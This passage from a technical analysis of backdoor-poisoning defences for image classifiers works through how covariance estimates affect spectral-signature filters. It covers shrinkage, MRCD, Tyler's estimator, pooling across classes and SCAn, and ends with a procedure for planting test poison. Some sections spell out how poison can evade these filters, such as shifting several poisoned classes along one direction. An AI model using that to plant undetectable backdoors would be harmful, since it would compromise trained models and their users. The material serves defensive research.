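| 0.01, without it | 499 | 0.072 | 0.14 |

The poison's direction has variance 0.79, down from 5.75 with the unshrunk Σ, and ranks 51st, behind the 50 large directions. A filter that uses the top principal direction would therefore check the wrong direction. The poison's direction would rank first only if ρ were below about 0.08.

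The poisoned and clean examples are still ten clean standard deviations apart after shrinkage, because whitening with the shrunk matrix stretches both the shift and the clean scatter in the poison's direction by 3.7 instead of 10. A filter given that direction could remove all the poison. Shrinkage prevents the filter from finding the direction, because the filter relies on whitened clean data having the same variance in every direction.

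The QUE score does not help because, with α = 4, it gives each of the 50 large directions over 40,000 times the weight of the poison's direction. The squared norm does better because it weights all directions equally after whitening. A random poisoned example has a larger squared norm than a random clean one 66% of the time, compared with 50% without whitening and 93% with the unshrunk Σ.

An intensity that is optimal for estimating the matrix can be this bad for detection because the two goals weigh errors differently. In the 500 low-variance directions, the shrunk estimate is about seven times too high. But the error is only 0.062 per direction, and the squares of these 500 errors add up to about 2, out of a total expected squared error of 544, which depends mostly on the large variances. Whitening divides by the estimate, so detection depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true variance.

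Ledoit and Wolf point out that their estimate can be better conditioned than the true covariance, meaning that the ratio of its largest to its smallest variance is lower. This happens when some true variances are close to zero and d/n is not negligible, because the sample then provides too little evidence to outweigh the target. In the running example, shrinking Σ lowers this ratio from 1,000 to 123. A lower ratio means that inverting the matrix amplifies noise less, but here the small variances are real and the filter relies on them.

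### Effective dimension

Shrinkage does reduce sampling noise, and the effective dimension describes by how much. Apart from a constant factor, the shrunk matrix is S + γI with γ = ρτ/(1−ρ). The added constant γ is known as a ridge. If λⱼ is the clean variance in direction j, the effective dimension is

λ₁/(λ₁+γ) + λ₂/(λ₂+γ) + … + λ_d/(λ_d+γ).

A direction with variance far above γ counts as almost 1, and a direction with variance far below γ counts as almost 0.

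The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance. It is 55 in the running example. *Robust subgaussian estimation with VC-dimension* (Depersin, 2020) contrasts error bounds for the mean that use the effective rank with bounds that use d. The sampling part is of order √(total variance/n) in the first kind of bound and √(d × largest variance/n) in the second, or about 1.05 and 4.5 in the running example. Rescaling clean data by (Σ + γI)^(−1/2) makes the total variance equal to the effective dimension and the largest variance just below 1, so the effective rank of the rescaled data nearly equals the effective dimension.

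For clean Gaussian data, S + γI therefore estimates Σ + γI with small relative spectral error once n is well above the effective dimension, even if n is below d. The next table shows the downside of lowering the effective dimension in the running example. The last two columns again apply to a defender who knows Σ and whitens with Σ + γI.

| Ridge γ | Intensity ρ | Effective dimension | Variance along the shift | Variance along the 50 large directions |
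|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 709 | 2.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.048 | 0.080 | 441 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.072 (Ledoit–Wolf) | 0.116 | 372 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3.7 | 0.87 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.73 |

The poison ranks first only when the effective dimension is above about 441, which leaves barely more than one example per effective dimension. To have ten examples per effective dimension, as in a projection to 50 dimensions, the defender would need a ridge of 3.7, or 370 times the clean variance along the shift.

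Sampling noise also makes a ridge act as if it were larger. According to a large-sample formula for ridge estimates, a ridge of 0.072 on the sample covariance of 500 clean examples has the same effect on new examples, on average, as a ridge of about 0.15 on the true Σ. The figures above that leave out sampling noise are therefore optimistic.

The accuracy guarantee applies to Σ + γI, not Σ. With γ = 0.072, estimating the clean variance along the shift as 0 instead of 0.01 would count as a relative error of only 12%, although the estimate would give the filter no information about the variance in that direction. The effective dimension also describes noise in clean data and does not limit what an attacker can do. The rates given earlier for efficient robust estimators depend on d, and replacing d with the effective dimension would need a new proof. Even if the replacement were valid, an effective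 dimension of 372 would make ε²d² + d about 720 examples, still more than the class has.

### Shrinkage alone is not robust

In practice, the defender shrinks an S that contains the poison. For the top-direction filter, this makes whitening pointless. If the class has sample variance s along one of its principal directions, whitening with the shrunk S changes it to

s/((1−ρ)s + ρτ).

This increases with s for every ρ above 0, so the principal directions keep their order after whitening. The top direction is therefore unchanged, and the filter of Tran and colleagues ranks the examples exactly as it would without whitening. Shrinkage causes this, because whitening without it would give every direction the same variance.

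Here are the options for the running example with Gaussian data and no sampling error. The last column gives the probability that a random poisoned example has a larger squared norm than a random clean one.

| Matrix used for whitening | Variance along the shift | Rank of that direction | Poisoned example further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0575 | 501st | 50% |
| Clean covariance | 5.75 | 1st | 93% |
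| Clean covariance, shrunk | 0.79 | 51st | 66% |
| Contaminated covariance | 1 | tied | 60% |
| Contaminated covariance, shrunk | 0.50 | 501st | 59% |

Larger outliers can make ordinary shrinkage much less accurate. In *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017) simulated 200 examples in 400 dimensions and moved 20% of them far out along the direction in which the clean data varied least. This raised the mean squared error of the Ledoit–Wolf estimate, per matrix entry, from 0.0007 to about 3.

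### Searching for a clean subset

Boudt and colleagues propose a robust alternative, the minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD). Like the robust estimate in the wine example, it looks for the h examples whose covariance has the smallest determinant, because outliers inflate the determinant. But it shrinks the covariance of each subset first, so the determinant is positive in any dimension.

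Trying every subset is impossible, so the algorithm improves a few starting guesses:

1. Centre each feature on its median and divide it by a robust measure of its spread.
2. Compute six simple robust estimates of the mean and covariance. For each, take the h examples closest to the mean.
3. For each of these subsets, find the smallest ρ that brings the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated variance down to a limit, 50 by default. Combine the six values into one ρ, using the largest if it is at most 0.1 and otherwise the median or 0.1, whichever is greater.
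4. Shrink the covariance of the subset with this ρ, compute the distance of all n examples from the subset's mean, and make the h closest examples the new subset.
5. Repeat step 4 until the subset stops changing. Do this from every starting subset whose own ρ is no larger than the common one, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

Without the combination rule in step 3, a starting subset containing outliers could force ρ up for all the starting subsets.

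The method works in any dimension, but h must not exceed the number of clean examples, which is 475 in the running example. The default is 75% of the class, or 375, which allows for up to 25% poison. A smaller h is safer but wastes data. In the simulations with 200 clean examples in 400 dimensions, the mean squared error was 0.0039 with all examples, 0.0053 with 75% and 0.0083 with half.

With 20% outliers and h at 75%, the error was 0.0062, almost as low as without outliers. With 40% outliers and the same h, the error was 0.58, and the average ρ was 0.63, up from 0.14 without outliers. An unusually large ρ can therefore be a sign that h is too big.

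The advantage is less clear for the inverse covariance, which whitening uses. In 400 dimensions with 20% outliers at the nearer of the two distances tested, the mean squared error of the inverse was 0.061 for the MRCD and 0.064 for Ledoit–Wolf, although the Ledoit–Wolf covariance had broken down. The two errors are close partly because the measure averages over all entries, so a badly wrong variance in a single direction hardly affects it. But a poison filter needs that direction, and the published errors don't show how well either method estimated it.

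#### What is proved about it

Boudt and colleagues prove that step 4 never increases the determinant and that, when ρ is above 0, no number of outliers can push the smallest estimated variance to zero. The second guarantee follows directly from adding ρτI, and a fixed matrix such as I would satisfy it too. The danger for a poison filter is instead that the estimated variance along the shift is too high.

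In *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD*, Schreurs, Vranckx and colleagues (2020) note that one can no longer prove a breakdown value (the share of outliers an estimator can withstand) for the fast algorithm. The algorithm may also stop at a subset that no single step improves, even if a better one exists. They cite simulations as evidence that it still works well. Neither paper bounds the relative spectral error when an attacker chooses the outliers, unlike the theorems for the efficient estimators discussed earlier.

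The MRCD also assumes that the clean data are roughly elliptical. Schreurs and colleagues relax this assumption by computing the same estimate from a table of similarities between pairs of examples (a kernel matrix). This table is n × n instead of d × d, so the computation is faster when n is much smaller than d.

#### The running example

With the default limit of 50, the poison cannot rank first in the running example, assuming that every feature mixes many principal directions, so that step 1 changes little. The class has variance 10 in the large directions and 0.0575 along the shift. Because the estimated variances can differ by at most a factor of 50, the variance along the shift after whitening is at most 0.0575 × 50/10 = 0.29 times that of the large directions. The poison could rank first only if the limit were above 174.

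The search for a clean subset would fail too. Without sampling noise, the limit of 50 leads to a ρ of about 0.27. After whitening with the resulting matrix, the squared distances of clean examples have a standard deviation of about 19, while the poison's shift adds about 5. If the algorithm keeps the closest 375 of the 500 examples, it excludes about 8 of the 25 poisoned ones, compared with 6 for a random choice. Repeating the process barely changes this. Starting from a clean subset would not help either, because the next step would add about 16 poisoned examples.

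By the same calculation, larger shifts leave less poison in the subset: about half stays if the shift is 20 clean standard deviations, and almost none if it is 30. Each round that excludes some poison lowers the estimated variance along the shift, which makes the remaining poison stand out more in the next round. The outliers in the simulations of Boudt and colleagues were at least 50 clean standard deviations out, so their success does not carry over to a shift of 10.

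Boudt and colleagues also applied the method successfully to a small real data set, the infrared spectra of 39 gasoline samples at 226 wavelengths. Six of the samples contained added ethanol. The researchers ran the method for a range of h and looked for a sudden change in the result. The change came at h = 34, when the subset had to include at least one ethanol sample. With h = 33, the distances identified all six. The ratio of examples to dimensions was 0.17, lower than in the running example, so the method can work with few examples if the outliers are far enough from the other data.

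### Giving every example the same influence

Tyler's estimator, another robust method, does not discard any examples. It takes data centred on a known mean and looks for a matrix C that satisfies

C = (d/n) × the sum of xxᵀ/(xᵀC⁻¹x) over all examples.

Each example gets a weight inversely proportional to its squared distance, which is measured with C itself. If an attacker makes an example a hundred times longer, xxᵀ and the squared distance both grow by a factor of 10,000, and the example's contribution stays the same. So an outlier can affect the result only through its direction (Sun, Babu and Palomar, 2014, *Regularized Tyler's Scatter Estimator*). The estimator determines C only up to a constant factor.

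If no subspace contains too many of the points, a solution exists once n is above d. For smaller classes, regularized versions mix in the identity matrix at each step:

1. Start with any invertible C.
2. Compute the weighted sum above and multiply it by 1 − w.
3. Add wI, rescale if necessary, and use the result as the new C.
4. Repeat until C stops changing.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for data from a continuous distribution, a unique solution exists exactly when n > (1−w)d, so in the running example the weight w on the identity must exceed 1/2. They also show that two regularized versions with different penalties lead to the same estimate, and they give algorithms that converge to it. *Regularized M-estimators of scatter matrix* (2014) also covers the choice of w, deriving the value that best recovers the shape of Σ under a squared-error criterion, which again isn't the same as detecting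 poison.

The minimum weight of 1/2 isn't directly comparable to a Ledoit–Wolf intensity, because the scale of C is different. In high dimensions, clean Gaussian examples all have nearly the same distance, so their weights are almost equal and C is close to a multiple of Σ + γI, where γ is the ridge that gives an effective dimension of (1−w)d. The existence condition therefore requires an effective dimension below n. At w just above 1/2, γ is about 0.034. Without noise or contamination, that would be small enough for the poison to rank first, but the noise is severe when there are about as many effective dimensions as examples.

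More generally, every subspace of dimension m smaller than d must contain a share of the examples below m/((1−w)d). If the 25 poisoned examples are identical, they lie on a single line through the centre and make up 5% of the class. The condition then requires 0.05 < 1/(1,000(1−w)), so w has to exceed 0.98 and the estimate is almost entirely the identity matrix.

The poison in the running example is scattered like the clean data and would not cause this problem, but the estimator does little to reduce its influence. With γ = 0.034 and ignoring noise, a clean example has a squared distance of about 500 and the poison's shift adds about 10, so a poisoned example gets only about 2% less weight. Tyler's estimator is more useful when some clean examples have much larger norms than others, as in heavy-tailed representations. Its guarantees cover existence, uniqueness and convergence, but they don't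 bound the relative spectral error when an attacker controls a share ε of the class.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The simplest estimate sets every off-diagonal entry to zero and keeps only each feature's variance. In the running example, this requires estimating 1,000 numbers instead of 500,500. With 500 clean examples, each variance has a standard error of about 6%. The estimate is also easy to make robust, because a feature's median absolute deviation is off by only about 6% when 5% of the values are extreme.

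How well a diagonal estimate works depends on whether the network's features line up with the principal directions of the clean data. If each feature in the running example were one of these directions, a robust diagonal estimate would be close to Σ itself. The poison would stand out in a single feature, and the filter could remove nearly all of it.

If the features were instead random mixtures of all the principal directions, each would have a variance of about 0.55, give or take 0.1. Dividing by such similar numbers hardly changes the data, so the result would be about as bad as no whitening. Real networks probably fall between these cases. A defender can check where a network falls by comparing how much the variances differ across features with how much they differ across principal directions, though the small variances along principal directions are hard to estimate.

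*MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines the diagonal estimate with conformal prediction, which calibrates a score without assuming a distribution. It measures how far a new example lies from a class and gives the example a p-value based on the share of the class's training examples that lie at least as far out. If the class mean and feature variances were known exactly, a clean example would get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

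In practice, Lin and colleagues have to estimate the mean and variances from the training examples. These examples helped determine the estimates and the new example didn't, so their distances are not strictly comparable. The researchers therefore study how quickly the estimated p-values approach the ideal ones. Even the ideal p-values limit only false alarms, not missed outliers, and they require training examples known to belong to the class, so a poison filter would need a clean reference set.

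### Correcting each variance separately

Linear shrinkage pulls all variances towards τ by the same proportion. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample principal directions but corrects each variance separately, using random matrix theory to predict how sampling noise spreads the variances. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) improves this correction with an estimator of the true variances that is consistent when n and d grow together, even if they form clusters, as in the running example. Ledoit and Wolf's *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices* gives an explicit formula that shrinks the inverse variances towards two targets instead of one.

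Nonlinear shrinkage could avoid the excessive pull towards 0.55, but it can't correct the estimated directions. A sample of 500 clean examples has no variance in at least 500 of the 1,000 dimensions, and the sample can't be used to tell these empty directions apart. Nonlinear shrinkage gives them all the same variance, ideally their true average. In the running example this average is about 0.034, because the empty directions mix those with variance 0.1 and those with variance 0.01. Where the clean variance is 0.01, even an ideal correction would therefore overestimate it by a factor of about three, compared with seven for linear shrinkage of Σ. Nonlinear shrinkage is also designed for clean data, so a poison filter would need a robust version.

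### A comparison with very few examples

Talur and colleagues compared some of these estimators on real representations in their study of unfamiliar chatbot requests. They call the regularized estimators "robust", by which they mean robust to a shortage of data, not to contamination. They used five or ten examples per category, estimated one 768 × 768 covariance from all categories together, and repeated each test 20 times with new training examples.

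The next table gives the average probability, in percent, that an unfamiliar request has a larger distance than a familiar one. The first column lists the data set and the number of examples per category.

| Data set | Examples in the covariance | Sample covariance, pseudoinverse | Diagonal only | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD coarse, 5 | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
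| SNIPS, 5 | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, 5 | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| CLINC150, 5 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150, 10 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 |

With 15 to 60 examples, all three regularized estimates were far better than the pseudoinverse. On the coarse version of ROSTD, the pseudoinverse flagged 66% of the familiar requests when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, while shrinkage flagged 16%. With 1,500 examples, regularization helped little, and the diagonal estimate was slightly worse than the plain sample covariance.

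The choice of regularized estimate mattered very little. On the three smaller sets, their results were within 0.5 points of one another, while results varied by about 3 points between repetitions. Estimating ρ with the Ledoit–Wolf formula was no better than fixing it at 0.1.

These results support using some form of shrinkage when a class is small and the reference data are clean. A poison filter faces a harder problem because it must estimate the covariance from data that may contain poison. Talur and colleagues computed the covariance from familiar requests only and then scored new ones, so no outlier could inflate the estimate. Unfamiliar requests also usually seem easy to recognise without an accurate covariance. With five examples per category, a score that used only the network's outputs, and no covariance, came within about 1.5 points of the best regularized estimate on every data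 set.

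## Borrowing examples from other classes

A multiple of the identity is a poor guess for the clean covariance because it has the same variance in every direction. The other classes in the training set can provide a better guess. If birds, trucks and cats all vary around their own means in roughly the same way, a defender can estimate a single covariance from all of them. With ten classes of 500 examples each, that estimate uses 5,000 examples instead of 500.

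### How pooling works

The pooled covariance takes three steps:

1. Compute the mean representation of each class.
2. Subtract from every example the mean of its own class.
3. Average the products (x − x̄_c)(x − x̄_c)ᵀ over all examples of all classes, where x̄_c is the mean of the class that x belongs to.

Without step 2, the differences between birds and trucks would count as ordinary variation. The result is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. (Subtracting an estimated mean removes 1/n of the variance in a class of n examples, which is 0.2% at 500 but 20% at five.)

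Pooling is standard in out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the method to Lee and colleagues (2018). It treats each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance, and scores a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. The covariance comes from data that the user trusts. Pooling also helps in a poison filter, where some of the data come from the attacker.

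### Two gains when one class is poisoned

Suppose the class in the running example is one of ten, each with 500 examples and the same Σ, and the other nine are clean. The 25 poisoned examples are 5% of their own class but 0.5% of the pool. Along the poison's shift, the target class has variance 0.0575 and the others 0.01, so the pooled variance is (0.0575 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.01475. After whitening, the target class has variance 0.0575/0.01475 ≈ 3.9 along the shift and 1 in every other direction. If the defender leaves the target class out of the pool, its whitened variance along the shift is 5.75, the same as with the true Σ.

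The next table leaves out sampling noise. Its last column gives the probability that a random poisoned example has a larger squared norm than a random clean one.

| Covariance from | Examples | Share poisoned | Variance along the shift | Squared separation | Poisoned example further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target class | 500 | 5% | 1.0 | 17 | 60% |
| All ten classes | 5,000 | 0.5% | 3.9 | 68 | 85% |
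| The nine others | 4,500 | 0% | 5.75 | 100 | 93% |

Even without a robust estimator, the clean classes in the pool keep the poison from inflating the covariance much, although some masking remains. With ten equal classes, the variance along the shift stays below 10 however far the attacker moves the poison.

The lower poison fraction also makes robust estimation easier. At ε = 0.005, the rate ε²d² + d is about 1,025 examples, and the pool has 5,000. The fast estimator of Duchi and colleagues needs 1/ε to be much larger than √d, and 1/ε is now 200 while √d is 32. Both comparisons ignore constants. Even if all 5,000 examples were clean, their sample variances would range from 0.31 to 2.09 when the true value is 1. Reducing the relative spectral error to 0.5 would take about 20,000 examples, or 40 classes of this size.

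### Is the poison visible above the noise?

With a known Σ, the variance along the shift has to exceed 2.41 to stand out in this class. Whitening with an estimate raises that figure. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, study the matrix S₂⁻¹S₁, where S₁ is the sample covariance of the data under test and S₂ comes from an independent reference sample. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the tested data after whitening with S₂. They prove that an unusually large true variance stands out only if it exceeds

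(1 + √(c + y − cy))/(1 − y),

where c is the dimension divided by the number of tested examples, and y is the dimension divided by the number of reference examples. This agrees with the threshold of Nadakuditi and Silverstein once one adds 1 to convert their signature into a variance. Wang and Yao do not need Gaussian data, but they do need y to be below 1, so the reference sample must have more examples than dimensions.

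With 500 target examples and 4,500 reference examples in 1,000 dimensions, c is 2 and y is 0.222. The square root is 1.33, so the threshold is 2.33/0.778 = 3.0. The poison's variance of 5.75 is well above that, so it should appear in the sample as a variance of about 11.2, while noise alone produces values up to 9.0.

The same theory predicts that the poisoned and clean examples, projected on the top direction, would be about 6.4 standard deviations apart, compared with eight for a known Σ. Removing the 37 highest scores would catch practically all the poison. With the estimated covariance, a poisoned example would have a larger squared norm than a clean one 91% of the time, compared with 93% for a known Σ. So if the classes share a covariance, the attack that defeated projection and shrinkage becomes easy to find.

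Wang and Yao require independent samples, which fits a reference without the target class. However, leaving the class out doesn't change how a filter that uses the top direction ranks the examples. If the target class has r times the variance of the other nine classes along some direction, whitening with the pool of all ten gives a variance of r/(0.1r + 0.9). This increases with r, so the order of the directions stays the same. On the pooled scale, the threshold of 3.0 becomes 2.5, and the poison's variance is 3.9. Leaving the class out does help scores that add up many directions, such as the squared norm.

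### Using a small trusted set

A defender could also take the reference from hand-checked examples. For the running example, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,600 clean examples, which can come from any mixture of classes that share Σ. This is nearly a third of the 5,000 training examples, so checking them would be a lot of work.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, build a detector called SCAn on such a set. They write each representation as the sum of a class identity, which is the same for all clean examples of a class, and a variation, whose distribution is the same in all classes. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. A poisoned class contains two identities. SCAn looks for them as follows:

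1. Estimate the covariance of the identities and the covariance S_ε of the variation from the clean set, using expectation maximisation.
2. Split each class into two groups at random and estimate both means.
3. Project the class on S_ε⁻¹ times the difference between the means, and reassign each example to the nearer group. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Measure how much the squared distances, whitened with S_ε, fall when each group has its own mean. Call the total J.
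5. Flag a class if its J, after rescaling, lies more than 7.39 robust standard deviations from the median over all classes.

Splitting a class with a borrowed covariance becomes clustering with a known covariance, the easier of the two clustering problems that Davis and colleagues studied.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn against their own attack, whose trigger works only on images from chosen source classes. The attacker adds correctly labelled "cover" images from other classes that also carry the trigger, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. This makes poisoned and clean representations more alike. On a set of traffic signs, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn falsely flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. Activation clustering, which splits each class using only its own representations, falsely flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, SCAn falsely flagged 0% and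 activation clustering 21.1%. SCAn used 1,000 clean images on both datasets.

SCAn still separated the target class when the clean set was 0.3% of the whole data set, and when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned. These results come from large data sets and heavy attacks, though. One per cent of the images in the ten-class running example is 50, and the ordinary covariance of 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions is not invertible. In most of the tests, the poisoned images made up 2% of the whole training set. If they all carry one label, they make up about 46% of an average traffic-sign class and 95% of an ImageNet class. Tang and colleagues estimate that a version of SCAn that checks images one by one as they arrive needs about 50 poisoned images before it becomes reliable, twice as many as the running example has.

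A clean set that the network did not train on may also vary more around the class means than the training examples do, because the network has fitted the training examples. Whitening would then understate the poison's signature.

### When classes do not share a covariance

A filter with a borrowed reference looks for directions in which one class varies more than the others. Poison produces such directions, but ordinary differences between classes can too.

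Suppose that along one direction the nine other classes have variance 0.01 and the clean examples of the target class have variance 0.06. For example, birds might vary more than trucks in some feature of their outline. After whitening with the covariance of the other nine classes, this direction has variance 6.0, and the poison's direction has 5.75. The filter would pick the harmless direction, remove the birds with the most unusual outlines, and catch about 2 of the 25 poisoned examples, as many as it would by removing examples at random. A ratio above 3.0 is enough to make a clean class look poisoned. A difference of that size in one direction out of 1,000 would not be surprising.

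Differences in overall scale cause a milder problem. If a clean class has twice the shared variance in every direction, noise alone raises its top sample variance to 18, above the poisoned class's 11.2, so a comparison between classes would flag the wrong one. But if the poisoned class had this larger scale, the poison would raise the variance in its direction from 2 to 2 + 4.75 = 6.75. That ratio of 3.4 is still above 3.0, so the filter could find the poison within the class.

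SCAn has the same weakness. Splitting a Gaussian at its centre reduces its variance by 64%, even though it is only one group. Ignoring sampling noise, a clean class with 7.5 times the shared variance along one direction would have as high a J as the class in the running example. A clean class can also contain two real groups. In a face data set, Tang and colleagues found that classes of people with both baby and adult pictures scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

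#### Measured differences between classes

Müller and Hein tested the assumption on three networks that classify ImageNet images. They whitened each class with the pooled covariance and measured the mean squared deviation of its variance from 1 along random directions. They then repeated the test after dividing each representation by its length, their remedy for classes whose representations differ in length.

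| Network | Deviation | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Taking square roots shows that a typical class variance is off by about 51% in SwinV2-B, 35% after normalization, and 22% in the ViT. Sampling noise can't explain this, since with 1,300 examples per class it would contribute only about 0.0015 before taking square roots.

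This measure is largely insensitive to the differences that matter most for a poison filter. In high dimensions, a random direction mixes all the principal directions, so the result depends almost entirely on the overall scale of the class. If a class had half the pooled variance in 500 directions and 1.5 times the pooled variance in the other 500, its deviation would be only 0.0005. A single direction with six times the pooled variance would add less than 0.0001. A filter needs the largest ratio of class variance to pooled variance over all directions, which Müller and Hein do not report.

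The reduction after normalization therefore mostly means that the classes have become more similar in scale. Normalization also spread SwinV2-B's rejections of familiar test images over more classes. At a threshold that rejects 5% of these images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after. If all classes fitted equally well, 5% of about 50,000 test images would come from roughly 920 classes, so clear differences between classes remain.

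Normalization improves detection. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the method missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports a larger effect for CIFAR-100, whose classes have 500 images, like those in the running example. An unfamiliar image scored as more unusual than a familiar one 66.9% of the time without normalization and 82.8% with it.

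A poison filter could normalize too, but dividing by length removes most of any shift along the class's own mean, because such a shift mainly changes the length. If the poison differs from clean examples mainly in that way, normalizing would remove most of the difference the filter relies on.

#### Other scores built on a shared covariance

Kim and Yoon add a second term to the normalized score, which measures how much an input's distances to the class means vary. These distances tend to vary less for unfamiliar images, because a familiar image is close to one mean and far from the others. On CIFAR-100, adding the term raised the figure from 82.8% to 83.8%. Despite its name, the term does not show whether the classes have different variances, because it uses the same covariance for every distance. In a poison filter, it would help only if poisoned images were less clearly associated with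 one class, but a successful backdoor associates them with the target class.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, also keep one covariance for all classes, but drop its low-variance directions before inverting it. They reason that a large pretrained network has many features that a given data set does not use, and that whitening would magnify the noise in them. Their rule keeps 99% of the total variance if the variances fall off quickly, and 95% otherwise. With three pretrained image networks and four data sets, the truncated distance beat both the ordinary Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances in 22 of 24 comparisons.

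The running example shows why this result does not carry over to poison filtering. Keeping 95% of the variance leaves 275 directions, and keeping 99% leaves 495. Both choices drop all 500 directions with variance 0.01. They also drop the poison's direction, because its pooled variance is only 0.01475.

### Mixing covariances instead of pooling them

If classes differ somewhat, a defender might want a compromise between the class's own covariance and the pooled one. Friedman's regularized discriminant analysis, a method for classification, estimates the covariance of class k as

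aS_k + (1−a)S_pool,

with a between 0 and 1. This is shrinkage with the pooled covariance as the target.

Including a share w of the target class's own covariance does not fix false signatures in a top-direction filter. It changes a variance ratio r to r/(wr + 1 − w), which leaves the order of the directions unchanged for any w below 1. In the bird example, the harmless direction outranks the poison at every a below 1. At a = 1, whitening uses only the class's own covariance, and no direction stands out. Scores that add up many directions get worse as a grows, because more of the poison enters the estimate. At a = 0.5, the squared separation falls to 28.

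In *Linear pooling of sample covariance matrices*, Raninen, Tyler and Ollila (2020) give each class's sample covariance its own weight when estimating the covariance of a target class. They choose the non-negative weights that minimise the expected squared error, summed over all matrix entries. These weights depend on how noisy each class's sample covariance is and on how much the true covariances overlap, measured by tr(Σᵢ Σⱼ). Both must be estimated from the data. *Linear shrinkage of sample covariance matrix or matrices under elliptical distributions*, a 2023 review, describes a version that adds a small multiple of the identity to make the result invertible.

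When all ten classes in the running example share Σ, the best weights are equal, at about 0.099 each, which gives the pooled covariance multiplied by 0.99. When classes differ, the method gives more weight to similar ones, so it might estimate the covariance of cats mainly from dogs. This could reduce false signatures, but squared error depends mostly on the large variances. The birds' extra variance of 0.05 along one direction would add only 0.0025 to the squared distance between two covariance matrices whose squared entries sum to about 5,005 each. This difference would hardly change the weights, even though it is large enough to hide the poison. A defender could instead choose similar classes by comparing whitened variances, and leave the suspected class's own covariance out of the weighted sum.

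### Classes of unequal size

In a long-tailed data set, a few classes are large and many are small. Pooling weights classes by size, so the pooled covariance mainly describes the large ones. The weights of Raninen and colleagues have the same effect. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, a class of 50 examples gets about a tenth of the weight of a class of 500, because its covariance estimate is much noisier. This weighting is sensible when the covariances are equal, but when they differ, small classes are the most likely to get false signatures because they contribute least to the reference.

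More reference examples also cannot make up for a very small target class. For a class of 60 examples with 3 poisoned (again 5%), the same shift, and 4,500 clean reference examples, the threshold rises from 3.0 to 5.95. This is just above the poison's variance of 5.75, so the poison would no longer show up in the top direction. With the true Σ, the threshold would be 5.1 and the poison would be barely visible.

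Comparing scores between classes can also mislead when the classes differ in size. The top sample variance of a clean class is higher when the class is small, because noise is stronger. SCAn's J sums over all examples, so it tends to grow with class size. A defender could compare each class with random clean subsets of the same size, or with simulated data.

### Several poisoned classes

Pooling depends on most of the other classes being clean in the direction of the poison's shift. If the attacker poisons several classes and shifts them all in the same direction, the reference contains the poison's signature too. The next table shows this for the running example, with the target class left out of the reference.

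| Poisoned classes out of ten | Variance along the shift after whitening |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

The variance is already below the threshold of 3.0 with three poisoned classes, and with all ten, pooling is no better than whitening the class with its own covariance. If the shifts are orthogonal, as they might be with unrelated triggers, the other poisoned classes add nothing along the target's shift, and the variance stays at 5.75 for each class.

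A trusted clean set avoids this dilution, but SCAn can still miss poisoned classes when there are many of them, because it compares each class with the median. Once more than half of the classes are poisoned, the median itself comes from a poisoned class. Tang and colleagues tested attacks on several classes at once by giving each target class its own trigger, using the same shape in different colours. With 1% of the data as the clean set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes at eight triggers. With 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes.

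An attack that broad is harder to hide. On ImageNet, poisoning more than half of the classes reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 76.3% to 71.1%. It also reduced the share of triggered images that the network misclassified as the attacker intended, from 99.3% to 58.4%. An attacker who has to defeat only plain pooling could poison far fewer classes, three out of ten in the running example, provided that the network places the poison along the same direction in each class.

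## Testing detection power and stating which guarantees remain

These shortcuts all depend on facts the defender cannot look up, such as the direction of the poison's shift or how similar the class covariances are. But the defender can add artificial poison of known size to classes that are probably clean and measure how much of it the filter removes.

### Planting shifts of known size

The test works on stored representations, so it doesn't require retraining the network:

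1. Write down n, d, the assumed ε, and the values of k and ρ or the rules for choosing them.
2. Take the principal directions of the other classes and pick some with high variance and some with low variance. Measure the variance λ of the class under test along each.
3. Choose m examples of the class at random and move them all by Δ√λ along one of these directions. Their separation is then Δ², which is a shift of Δ clean standard deviations.
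4. Run the whole filter from the start, including the choice of k and ρ. Keep the assumed ε fixed, because a defender would not know m.
5. Count how many planted examples it removes, and how many others.
6. Repeat with other examples, directions and classes. Plot the share of planted examples removed against Δ, with a separate curve for each m and each level of variance.
7. Run the filter on the same classes with nothing planted.

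Step 2 takes its directions from other classes because 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions have zero sample variance along 501 orthogonal directions, and a shift along any of these would look infinitely large relative to that variance. Along a direction fixed beforehand, the variance can be estimated from 500 examples with a standard error of about 6%.

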